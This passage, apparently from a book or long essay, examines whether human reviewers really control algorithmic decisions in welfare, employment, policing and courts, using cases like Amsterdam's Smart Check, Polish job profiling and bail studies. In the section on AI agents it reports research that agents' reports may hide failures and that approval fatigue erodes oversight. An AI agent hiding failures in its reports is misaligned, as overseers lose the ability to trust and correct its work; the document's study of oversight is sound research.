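Amsterdam came close to trying this with Smart Check (*Slimme Check*), an algorithm that flagged social assistance applications for further investigation. It used 15 data points, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, and an employee then checked the result.

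According to the city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam, it consulted its participation council, a group of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups. In late 2021 the developers showed the council the algorithm's purpose, data and parameters, the bias analysis and the expected effects on employees' work. The council questioned them, deliberated on its own, and in March 2022 advised the city to stop. It thought that treating year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It also objected to processing so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities, and to the lack of democratic control.

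The council could only advise. The developers removed variables that might discriminate and continued, and the city tested the algorithm on real applications from April to August 2023. In the city's evaluation, Smart Check seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's summary, an investigation by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw found that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women.

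In November 2023 an outside researcher, Hans de Zwart, recommended ending the project. The responsible alderman stopped it the same month because he could not be sure of preventing discrimination. Two parties on the city council then asked for a technical session on the algorithm and its evaluation, and in April 2024 the council endorsed his decision.

The residents on the participation council found a real problem without building a model, which is encouraging for Green's second stage. But their advice alone did not stop the pilot, and the city council voted only after the algorithm had processed live applications. By then, the participation council no longer existed. Under Green's proposal, the vote would have come before the pilot.

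Stopping Smart Check also had a drawback, because investigators kept using the old method, which had wrongly flagged more people in the city's own comparison. An approval body that examines only the new system will miss the faults of the process that system would replace.

Several American jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition or predictive policing, though Green notes that campaigners had to overcome strong resistance from police agencies.

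### Who checks the approvers

Approval is worth little if the approving body learns only what the agency wants it to know. The Robodebt proposal that went to a Cabinet committee did not explicitly mention income averaging. Amsterdam was far more open, but even there the participation council relied on a presentation by the people who had built the algorithm. According to the Pulitzer Center, the journalists later used a public records request to obtain several versions of the algorithm and data on how it had assessed real applicants. A review body should get such material without having to ask for it, and should have money to hire its own expert.

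It is less clear how much expertise the members themselves need. Autor (2026), reviewing Kasy's book, says informed citizens can understand what an algorithm maximises, what data it uses and which choices it can make. *From Democratic Control to Generative Risk*, another review, objects that the book may understate technical matters such as explainability. Amsterdam's experience partly supports both views. Ordinary residents could see what was wrong with using someone's year of birth, but even the city's specialists could not establish whether the finished model discriminated.

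A well-informed majority may still accept harm to a minority. In Austria, being older, female, disabled or a citizen of a non-EU country lowered a job seeker's predicted short-term prospects, and people in the lowest group mostly went to an outside institution. People there disagree about whether this was discrimination. Most voters will never be in the lowest group, and they might approve a system that spends less on those who are.

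Green's outright bans would protect minorities from some of this, but legislators also have to agree on the bans, and he found few in existing policies. Courts are another protection. The Dutch government introduced SyRI, a secret system for detecting welfare fraud, despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State. Civil rights activists had to sue to get it banned (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*).

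Approval can also go out of date. In the example of the 400 places, moving the threshold by one point changed as much as all the caseworkers could. The council's approval therefore settles little if management can adjust the system afterwards. The council would have to specify which changes need a new vote, because voting on every software update would be impractical.

Green designed his remedy for government, and a bank's customers have no equivalent of a city council to persuade. In a passage that Autor quotes, Kasy argues that people who want to change a profit-seeking company's objectives need "strategic leverage over the profits" of those in control. A regulator that can refuse a licence has such leverage, and so does a union that can call a strike, but bank customers who dislike a credit score usually have neither power.

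### Case review in an approved system

Even a system that deserves its approval will get individual cases wrong. If an algorithm is right about 97 per cent of 10,000 job seekers, 300 people get the wrong recommendation. A public hearing in the spring also cannot help a bookkeeper whose circumstances change in the autumn, when their father finds a day-care place.

Green would keep human reviewers. In his table, people stay in charge of decisions that need much discretion and may supervise trustworthy algorithms in routine matters. He would still hold reviewers responsible for their mistakes, but less so if the agency should never have used the system or gave them a task nobody could do well.

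He is more sceptical of review on request, because it asks people to act after the harm is done and relies on reviewers to recognise the algorithm's errors. His demand for evidence therefore conflicts with laws that grant a review whether or not it improves decisions. It also leaves out an argument for reviewers that experiments on accuracy cannot refute, which is Engin and colleagues' view that a person should answer for certain decisions even if the algorithm is more accurate.

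The employment service could combine the two kinds of oversight. Its application for approval would describe the review procedure, including the time per case, the information on the reviewer's screen and the results of a trial. The service would then report what the reviews found. If 40 of 300 reviews in the first year concern relatives who now have day care, caseworkers can correct those 40 files, and the council can require a new box on the form, which would also help people who never asked for a review.

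## Does a reviewer with the last word really decide?

Even with an approved system and fifteen minutes per case, the employment service may find at the end of the year that its caseworkers changed almost none of the system's recommendations. As with the Durham officers and their risk tool, this could mean that they agreed with the recommendations. But they may also have stopped checking because it took effort and rarely made a difference, which would have passed the real authority to whoever designed the system.

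### What authority does to effort

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) ask when an organisation should give the final choice to a person and when to a machine. They adapt a 1997 model by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, who studied the same question for a superior and a subordinate.

In the employment service version of the model, each job seeker could get one of several treatments, and at first nobody knows how good each one is. The caseworker's favourite is worth b to her and αB to the deployer. The deployer's favourite is worth B to the deployer and βb to the caseworker. The parameters α and β range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the two sides' interests align. When both equal 1, each side values the other's favourite as much as its own. Another treatment is so bad for both sides that neither would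 choose without knowing more about the treatments. A neutral option, such as leaving the case as it is, is worth zero to both.

The system identifies these values with probability E, its reliability. The caseworker discovers them with probability e, her effort, which gives her disutility g(e). The deployer first assigns authority, and the caseworker then decides how hard to work. Whoever has authority picks the option they prefer if they know the values, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation. If neither knows the values, the job seeker gets the neutral option.

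The deployer can therefore expect

human authority: eαB + (1 − e)EB

machine authority: EB + (1 − E)eαB

and the caseworker can expect

human authority: eb + (1 − e)Eβb − g(e)

machine authority: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − g(e)

She works until the added burden of a little more effort equals its benefit to her. If b is 1 and the burden of effort is e²/2, she chooses e = 1 − βE when she has authority and e = 1 − E when the machine has it. She therefore works harder when she has authority, unless β is 1, and she works less as the system gets better in either case.

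Suppose α is 0.8, β is 0.5 and B is 1. At a reliability of 0.6, a caseworker with authority chooses an effort of 0.7, and the deployer gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.740. If the machine has authority, her effort drops to 0.4 and the deployer gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.728.

| Reliability of the system | Effort, human authority | Deployer's payoff | Effort, machine authority | Deployer's payoff |
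|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.40 | 0.728 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.765 | 0.30 | 0.772 |

The payoff equations imply that the deployer should leave authority with the caseworker at a reliability of 0.6 and give it to the machine at 0.7, with the switch at two-thirds. The working paper also includes a shortcut formula for this type of effort cost, which would favour the machine at both reliabilities, but the formula appears to invert the ratio of the two effort levels.

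Neither arrangement gives one side all the control. At a reliability of 0.6, a caseworker with authority makes her own choice in 70 per cent of cases and accepts the system's recommendation in 18 per cent. In the other 12 per cent, neither has any information. If the system has authority, her information still determines the decision in 16 per cent of cases, because the system sometimes has no recommendation.

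In this model, an imperfect system can also be worse for the deployer than none. Without a system, the caseworker raises her effort to 1 and the deployer gets 0.8, which is more than any payoff in the table. The deployer should buy the system only once its reliability reaches 0.75, and should then let the machine decide. A deployer with a free choice would therefore never combine this system with a human who has the last word. This is partly because the simple cost function lets an unaided caseworker find out everything. The paper's general version rules that out by setting a prohibitively high cost for complete certainty.

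Athey and colleagues draw some odd conclusions from the loss of effort. A deployer may prefer a less reliable system than it could have, so that its staff stay alert. It may even want a system biased towards recommendations its staff dislike, because they will work harder to avoid accepting them.

The bookkeeper would have reason to object to such a system, but the model gives affected people no payoff, so it can show which arrangement suits the deployer but not how much job seekers would lose. At a reliability of 0.7, moving authority from the caseworker to the machine raises the deployer's payoff by 0.007. It also doubles the share of cases in which nobody learns anything, from 10.5 to 21 per cent. Among 10,000 job seekers, another 1,050 would be left as they are, for a gain that management might not notice.

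### When agreeing pays better than checking

A caseworker may stop checking even if the system is worse at the job than she is. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, describe a reviewer who can either accept a recommendation or work out the case herself. A correct result brings her a reward, r, and a wrong one a penalty, p. Working out the case costs her c in time and concentration, whether or not she gets it right. She does best by accepting the recommendation if

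P(system) ≥ P(reviewer) − c / (r + p)

where each P is the chance of being correct.

Suppose the caseworker is right 85 per cent of the time when she checks a case, and the system is right 78 per cent of the time. A correct decision is worth 5 euros to her, in some mixture of pay, praise and satisfaction, and a wrong one costs her 5 euros. Checking raises her chance of being right by 7 percentage points, which is worth 0.07 × 10 = 0.70 euros to her. If avoiding the effort of checking is worth more to her than 0.70 euros, she is better off accepting the system's decision. The deployer then gets 78 correct decisions in 100, although its reviewer could have made 85.

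The bookkeeper has far more at stake. If a place on the course would raise her earnings by 8,000 euros, as in the earlier example, 7 percentage points are worth 560 euros to her. The caseworker leaves this out of her calculation unless she cares about the bookkeeper or the service holds her accountable for mistakes.

The reviewer in this rule knows exactly how accurate she and the system are. If she defers to it, she isn't showing the failure of attention or judgement that psychologists usually blame for automation bias. Training may help a caseworker who trusts the system too much, but it won't help one who has correctly worked out that checking isn't worth her effort. The service could find out which problem it has by giving some caseworkers more time. If they start to catch mistakes, the effort of checking had probably been stopping them.

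Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for reviewers who solve a case themselves and get it right. In the example, a bonus of about 82 cents (0.70/0.85) would remove the incentive to defer to a worse system. They tested this on 180 people who classified 30 distorted photographs with advice from an AI system. The AI tended to do better than people on ten of the photographs, people tended to do better on another ten, and the two did about equally well on the rest.

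One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus if they had solved the photograph themselves. For the remaining group, the bonus was 6 pence but applied only where the AI was unsure. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance on the AI and improved the results. With the flat 3-pence bonus, participants began to pursue the bonus even when doing so made their answers less accurate.

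A welfare office would struggle to copy this. The researchers knew what was in each photograph and could pay for correct answers immediately. The employment service never learns what would have happened to the bookkeeper under the other decision, so it can't pay caseworkers for correct answers. It can more easily reduce the effort of checking, by giving caseworkers more time and a screen that shows the file.

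### Poland's half a per cent

From 2014 to 2019 Poland ran a system much like the one in the job-seeker example. Job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles using a score based on 24 questions, and the profile determined what help a person could apply for. About a third were put in the third profile, and most centres had almost nothing to offer them. A counsellor interviewed the person, entered the answers and could change the profile the software proposed.

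Counsellors changed 0.58 per cent of all profiles, according to ministry figures from 2015 that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. They don't give the number of cases or the months covered. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites early statistics of just under one case in 100, which is consistent with this figure. But 49.3 per cent of counsellors had changed at least one profile. If all counsellors handled similar numbers of people, those who made changes did so in about 1.2 per cent of their cases.

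To make a change, the counsellor had to type a justification, and a highlighted message reminded her that the software recorded every change, which the ministry could inspect later. Fear of punishment, which the Dutch regulator mentions, was one reason for the low rate of changes, but according to AlgorithmWatch, staff mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail.

Counsellors worked under severe time pressure. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, which left 16 for the interview. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question. In 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less, or at most 15 seconds per question. Some questions had more than 20 possible answers.

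Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also interviewed counsellors and found that they shaped the result before there was anything to override, so the computer did not decide alone. The unemployed person heard an open question and never saw the list of possible answers, so the counsellor had to choose the closest one. The list of obstacles to work did not include homelessness. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" if a homeless client seemed to lack only an address, and poor job-search skills if the problem was hygiene. A counsellor could also make sure that a homeless client ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

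If someone said he would commute three hours a day for good enough pay, the counsellor had to decide within seconds whether this counted as readiness to commute. Some counsellors skipped questions because they thought they already knew the answers.

A later article by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, describes counsellors who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it. They worked around it instead of openly correcting it. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) offers an explanation taken from the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French state monopoly whose rules covered nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, which gave them power that nobody had intended. Strict rules shift discretion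 to the points where uncertainty remains. In a Polish job centre, that point came when a counsellor chose which box to tick for a person's answer.

The 0.58 per cent therefore understates the counsellors' influence. A decision that a counsellor made through the answers they entered was harder for unemployed people to challenge than an override, which left a written reason. They could not see which answer the counsellor had entered, and they had no procedure for appealing against their profile. If a ministry discourages overrides to make decisions more uniform, counsellors may still decide cases through the answers they enter, without the ministry being able to see it.

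Job centres also differed in ways that a national average mostly hides. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer's result was final in practice at many of them, while others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. Some staff adjusted results to meet the unemployed person's expectations. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, attributes the strength of oversight to policy, organisation, professional norms and technology, whereas earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking.

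### Rules that favour agreement

In Poland the justification, the log and the short interviews all pushed counsellors towards agreement. Other deployers have used some of the same means.

Requiring reviewers to give reasons for only one answer can push them towards the other. The UK Home Office uses a tool that recommends immigration cases for enforcement action. According to documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International and reported by the Guardian in 2024, officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but only had to click a button to accept one. The Home Office replied that a caseworker reviewed every recommendation.

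Under the effort rule, such a duty can lead a reviewer to accept a less accurate system. Suppose checking a case costs her 50 cents' worth of effort and writing a justification for disagreeing costs another euro. If she expects to disagree in one case in five, the expected cost of checking rises from 50 to 70 cents. With the stakes as before, a reviewer who is right 85 per cent of the time now accepts any system that is right at least 78 per cent of the time, down from 80 per cent. She may also check a case, find a mistake and let it stand because the explanation would take too long.

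A deployer can also limit the direction in which reviewers can override a system. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer it again. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software proposes one of five risk levels, which determines the protection she gets. The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the proposed level in 95 per cent of cases. Eticas did not have the Interior Ministry's own data, so the figure needs some caution.

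Officers could raise the level but not lower it. The rule is sensible, because a woman could be killed if an officer wrongly lowered her level. But it also means that the 95 per cent includes every case in which an officer thought the level too high and could not change it, so the figure does not measure agreement. More worryingly, it does not show how many of the women whom the software placed at low risk had told the officer something that should have raised their level.

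Targets influence reviewers' decisions more directly. The American company naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used an algorithm to predict how long older patients would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 3 per cent of the prediction, and later within 1 per cent. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. UnitedHealth maintained that the algorithm was only a guide and was not used to decide what the insurance covered.

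An employee under such a target may still have the full right to depart from the prediction in any single case. If the company measured averages, she could give one patient five more days, but only by taking them from other patients. Low override rates under a target are evidence of how the company manages its employees. The deployer has decided that the predictions should stand, so it has real authority over the result even though an employee's name is on each file.

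### The judges who ignored their tool

By contrast, *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) found that judges in Pennsylvania overwhelmingly ignored a risk assessment that the state introduced for sentencing in July 2020. The tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, and it was meant to help judges find candidates for alternatives to prison. Pruss approached 86 judges and interviewed 15 of them, and their descriptions of the tool included "useless".

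She did not measure an override rate, and 15 volunteers may not represent the state's judges. But the volunteers were probably more familiar with such tools than their colleagues, and even those who strongly supported risk assessment disliked this tool. The state sentencing commission's first analysis also found no effect on sentences.

Pruss attributes the result partly to the tool's history, not to distrust of algorithms. After more than 100 public statements, most of them hostile, the commission had removed the tool's most disputed features one at a time, including the display of a defendant's risk score. Judges ultimately saw only a small box. It read "Additional Information" for defendants with low or high risk, to suggest ordering a background report, and "NA" for everyone else. Counties already had their own customs about when to order these reports. Judges were also poorly informed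 about the tool.

Before the launch, an outside audit projected how the tool would make practice more consistent between counties, assuming that judges would follow every suggestion. A deployer that estimates a system's benefits this way will be wrong whenever its reviewers use their own judgment and reject some of the suggestions.

Pennsylvania's courts do not seem to be an exception. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk assessment in criminal justice, most of it American, and find high rates of override and at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The review was not exhaustive, but this evidence contradicts the common assumption that people defer to a machine whenever it offers advice.

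Pennsylvania judges were freer to ignore their tool than the Polish counsellors were, although the two tools did different things. A judge who ignored the box carried on as before, while a counsellor who rejected a profile had to write an explanation that the ministry might read. Judges are also independent, and no manager limits them to four-minute interviews. Automation bias may affect both groups, but working conditions probably account for much of the difference. Pruss also cites police and legal professionals who feared that new tools would monitor them and resisted by delaying or by spoiling the data. People with enough power over their own work can keep real authority even if the designers didn't intend it.

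### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose the employment service finds that three caseworkers each overrode 20 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 2 per cent. Anna reads every file and overrides whenever she disagrees. Boris reads every file and disagrees 120 times, but overrides only 20 times because he is afraid of his supervisor. Clara reads no files and overrides the recommendations for the 20 people who phone to complain.

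| Invented results | Anna | Boris | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2 per cent | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Typical time per case | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Planted errors corrected, out of 50 | 42 | 7 | 1 |
| Share of disagreements acted on | 20 of 20 | 20 of 120 | Unknown |

If the system is usually right, a conscientious reviewer will rarely override it, so Anna's 2 per cent override rate may be what the service should want. Asking her to override more often would lead to worse decisions. Clara also overrides 2 per cent of cases, but she lets the system decide unless someone complains.

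The time log shows that Clara does not read the files, since nobody can read one in 40 seconds. But a long time on the screen does not prove that a reviewer was reading. The log also cannot distinguish Anna from Boris.

A better test is to plant deliberately wrong recommendations, as the Dutch regulator suggests. Fifty planted errors are enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 42 from one who catches 7, but too few to rank two good reviewers, because a score of 42 has a margin of error of about five either way. The service must also catch the false refusals before the letters go out. Planted errors test only what a reviewer can find in the file. To learn whether caseworkers ask about day care, the service would have to send them someone posing as a job seeker who has found day care.

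Boris does badly on this test, but he knows which recommendations are wrong, so sending him on a course about the algorithm would waste money. The service can discover his problem with the regulator's other method, in which caseworkers sometimes decide before they see the recommendation. The service then counts how often they disagreed with the recommendation and how often they gave way to it. The share of disagreements a reviewer acts on is the closest measure of real authority. A reviewer who acts on all 20 of her disagreements has that authority, while one who suppresses 100 out of 120 mostly doesn't.

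Override rates for each caseworker are easy to collect and often informative. If the office assigns cases at random and everyone overrides about 2 per cent of them, each caseworker would usually have between 11 and 29 overrides in 1,000 cases. Someone with none, or with 80, is following a different policy from her colleagues. Similar rates prove little, as the example of Anna, Boris and Clara shows. In Poland, half of the counsellors had never changed a profile, which would have been a good reason to look at how they worked. Finding out whether reviewers' changes are correct requires evidence about outcomes.

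### How courts look for real authority

An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR "by fabricating human involvement", according to guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities that the Dutch regulator quotes.

The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 went further, because the human in that case worked for a different company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency gave her the score and an outline of its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it made no decisions, since the lender chose whether to grant the loan.

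The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument for cases in which the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. The EU judges worried that there would be a gap in protection if only the lender counted as making a decision. The borrower could then demand an explanation only from the lender, which did not know how the score worked, while the agency that did know would owe her nothing under the rules on automated decisions.

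This test concerns real rather than formal authority, but it is vague. The Court named no percentage, and "draws strongly" could refer to how often the decision agrees with the score or how much the score caused the decision. Anna's decisions match the recommendations 98 per cent of the time, but she makes them by reading the files. A court that saw only that figure might treat her like Clara. To show that its caseworkers decide, an employment service would need the other figures in the table.

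Austria's courts have applied this test to the public employment service's profiling algorithm. The service planned to use it nationwide from January 2021, with counsellors making the final decision. In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the algorithm, partly because it expected counsellors to adopt the results routinely. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban four months later, reasoning that the decision remained with the counsellors.

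The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that ruling in December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. It held that the counsellors' right to make the final decision did not settle the matter, and sent the case back for findings on how far their decisions would depend on the algorithm's result. If they depended on it heavily, the sorting would itself be an automated decision, and the service would need a law that authorised the sorting and protected job seekers.

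The lower court had a difficult task because the service had never used the system in regular operation and had no full year of overrides to count. The instructions to counsellors are weak evidence, since Poland also told its staff that they could change the result. A judge would learn more from the planned length of an interview, what a counsellor must do to disagree with the system, and whether a manager will ask her about it, and would learn the most from a pilot that planted errors in the system's results.

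### Forty steps and one approval

In the cases so far, the reviewer has had one recommendation to accept or reject. Newer systems, called AI agents, carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. An agent at the employment service might read the bookkeeper's file, request her employment record, look up vacancies, write to two training providers, compare their replies and draft the decision. The caseworker approves either some of these steps along the way or only the draft decision.

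*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people cannot properly oversee AI agents as developers now build them. An agent produces plans, searches and messages faster than anyone can read them. It also keeps asking for permission to continue, and after enough requests, people approve them without paying attention, a habit known as approval fatigue. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. The agent's reports may not help, since they can hide failures.

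In an invented example, the agent takes 40 steps and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and a caseworker has fifteen minutes to review its work. If the mistakes are independent and any one of them spoils the result, only about 67 decisions in 100 will be sound. If the caseworker divides her time equally among the steps, she has about 22 seconds for each, roughly as long as Polish counsellors had for a question. If she reads only the draft decision, she may miss a mistake made in step 6, because the draft presents it as a fact.

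Mitchell and colleagues also expect overseers to get worse with time. They draw on an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator must still take over in the hardest cases. Under the effort rule, a caseworker who has stopped assessing people herself becomes less accurate, and each assessment takes her more effort. If her accuracy falls from 85 to 80 per cent and the stakes and effort stay the same, the minimum accuracy at which she will accept the system falls from 78 to 73 per cent. Any increase in effort lowers that minimum further.

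Their position paper combines findings from other studies, many of them on programmers and students. It does not measure how caseworkers supervise agents, and the decline may be slower in an office where caseworkers still meet job seekers. The risk is still plausible enough to plan for. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in pauses at important points, and deployers to rotate overseers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. The employment service could have caseworkers handle one case in ten from start to finish without the agent. In the other cases, it could make the agent stop twice, once before it writes to anyone outside the service and once before it rules out a course. The caseworker would have about seven minutes for each stop, but would have to accept most of the other steps without checking them.

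## Do reviewers' overrides make decisions better?

A caseworker who reads every file and acts on every disagreement has real authority, but she may still be wrong. To find out, the employment service would have to decide what counts as a good result and compare the people she chose with those the algorithm would have chosen.

Suppose an algorithm selects a young man for a course, but a caseworker gives his place to the bookkeeper. The young man would have applied for jobs during the course, whereas the bookkeeper wants to finish it before applying.

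| Expected result (invented numbers) | Recommendation stands | Caseworker overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper has a job within three months | 31 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Young man has a job within three months | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Bookkeeper's earnings over two years | 30,000 euros | 38,000 euros |
| Young man's earnings over two years | 38,000 euros | 34,000 euros |

The service counts how many people find jobs within three months. The override lowers the expected number for these two people from 0.76 to 0.60, so it will look like a mistake in the service's statistics. The bookkeeper gains 8,000 euros from the decision and would call it a good one, but the young man loses 4,000 euros and would not.

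A sentencing judge may want to punish or deter as well as prevent reoffending, so her departure from a risk score need not be a mistake about risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted payoff problem. They cite a tentative simulation for Virginia, where a risk tool recommends some offenders for alternatives to prison. It suggests that if judges had always followed the tool, fewer people would have gone to prison and slightly more would have reoffended. Whether the judges' overrides made things worse therefore depends on how one weighs imprisonment against crime. Researchers who want to avoid this problem often study bail, because in some American courts the judge may consider only whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another offence.

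### Results that nobody sees

Even with an agreed aim, many of the results needed to judge overrides are missing. A judge who detains a man despite the algorithm's recommendation to release him never learns whether he would have come back to court. Employers have no performance records for applicants they turned away, and the employment service has no course results for people it refused.

Detained defendants may be riskier than released defendants with the same score, because judges can act on information the score leaves out. If a judge detained a man because of a threat he made, for example, assuming he would have behaved like released defendants with his score would understate his risk and make a sensible override look pointless.

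Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, avoided this problem by studying a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. Defendants there were assigned to judges more or less at random, once the researchers controlled for time and shift, so the judges saw similar defendants. But they released different shares of them.

An invented example shows why this helps. Among defendants with low scores, one judge releases 80 per cent, and 12 per cent of those released get into trouble. Another judge releases 90 per cent, and 13 per cent of those released get into trouble. If the pattern continues, releasing everyone with a low score would raise the figure to 14 per cent, whether a judge or the algorithm made the decision, although no judge has released the whole group.

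The researchers repeated this estimate at many cut-off scores and compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

Δ = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same share

Misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested again before the case ends. A positive Δ means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than the algorithm's would have at the same release rate. Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge may override the algorithm just to release more people. If she still releases them in the order the algorithm ranks them, her Δ is zero. The measure therefore tests how well judges choose whom to release, but not whether they release the right number of people.

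### Sixty-two judges and their algorithm

The sample covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm added up points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges, then recommended release or detention. The judges departed from its recommendation in 18 per cent of cases.

On average, these overrides raised the share of released people who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, compared with letting the algorithm choose the same number of people to release. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 69 per cent did worse than a random draw. The remaining 10 per cent beat the algorithm, but that figure has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the true share could be a fifth of the judges or almost none.

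Judges who detained more defendants did not have lower misconduct rates among those they released. Of the defendants released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, against an estimated 14.7 per cent if the city had released everyone. As the researchers conclude, releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate, but it would also raise the number of cases, from about 13 per 100 defendants when 83 per cent were released to about 15.

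The results barely changed when the researchers counted only new violent offences, or when they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society. A different goal, such as preventing violence, therefore seems unlikely to explain the judges' performance. A more advanced algorithm did better still, outperforming 95 per cent of the judges.

A better defence is that these judges had little chance to learn anything useful. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link and no questions from the judge. A caseworker who talks to the bookkeeper for fifteen minutes has a much better chance of finding a decisive fact.

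The evidence from other fields is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations hired worse employees, and another in which doctors usually had no measurable justification for departing from a heart-treatment guideline. But they also cite research showing that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

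### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for people with similar records. Experience, sex, race, party and legal training did not predict which judges were better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but that estimate is rough because it is based on only 62 judges.

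The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used private information, which is whatever a reviewer knows and the algorithm does not. To test this, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, so whatever else they used helped them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by sticking to their own habits than by responding to the details of each case.

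Weaker judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports contained real warning signs, such as a violent charge. In a survey that 28 judges answered, the better ones gave less weight to race when setting cash bail and more to mental health, drug use and money.

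The researchers also looked at how judges ruled after seeing a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. A judge can learn almost nothing from such a case about the next defendant, yet release rates over the following four shifts fell by 5.4 percentage points, and by 10 points for non-white defendants. The fall came from the weaker judges, and misconduct did not measurably decline.

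Angelova and colleagues' group of better judges includes some who may well have done worse than the algorithm, because they put a judge in the group if the probability that she did worse was below 90 per cent. The better judges also ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. If those measures helped people avoid misconduct, some of the judges' apparent skill at prediction was skill at choosing support. That would still be a good reason to let them decide, but comparing them with an algorithm that recommends only release or detention is a poor way to measure that skill.

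### With and without the score in Dane County

A randomised trial can avoid much of the guesswork. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports one from Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial used the Public Safety Assessment, which scores the risks that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. Court staff gave the judge the scores and a recommendation in even-numbered cases, and the judge decided without them in odd-numbered cases.

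The paper reports preliminary data on 1,891 cases. Its counts give these percentages:

| | Without the scores | With the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 943 | 948 |
| Release on a signature, without cash bail | 74.8 per cent | 74.4 per cent |
| Missed court | 29.3 per cent | 29.7 per cent |
| New criminal activity | 28.0 per cent | 27.3 per cent |
| New violent criminal activity | 5.2 per cent | 6.3 per cent |

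The scores made almost no difference overall. The share released on a signature rose from 79 to 84 per cent among women and fell from 74 to 72 per cent among men, but Imai and colleagues treat these differences as only suggestive.

The trial tests whether showing a judge the scores improves decisions, not whether her overrides are right. The table would look the same if good and bad overrides cancelled out, or if the scores added little to what she could see in the police affidavit and the criminal record.

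A later analysis of the Dane County trial addresses the question more directly. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it found that following the tool's recommendations alone would have produced more errors than judges made without the tool, mostly because the tool recommended cash bail too often. This finding and the result for the 62 judges can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. The Dane County comparison includes the threshold at which the tool recommends cash bail, while Angelova and colleagues deliberately removed the threshold by holding the release rate fixed. An algorithm can rank people well by risk and still have a threshold that is far too strict. Overrides that correct for the threshold would then help, even if the judge ranks people less accurately than the algorithm does.

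If most overrides in an office go in the same direction, management should therefore look at its threshold before it blames its reviewers.

### Broken scores at a child-welfare hotline

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. A worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop a case that scored 18 or more for the risk that the child would later have to leave home. For some time, the system wrongly read certain entries as zero, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

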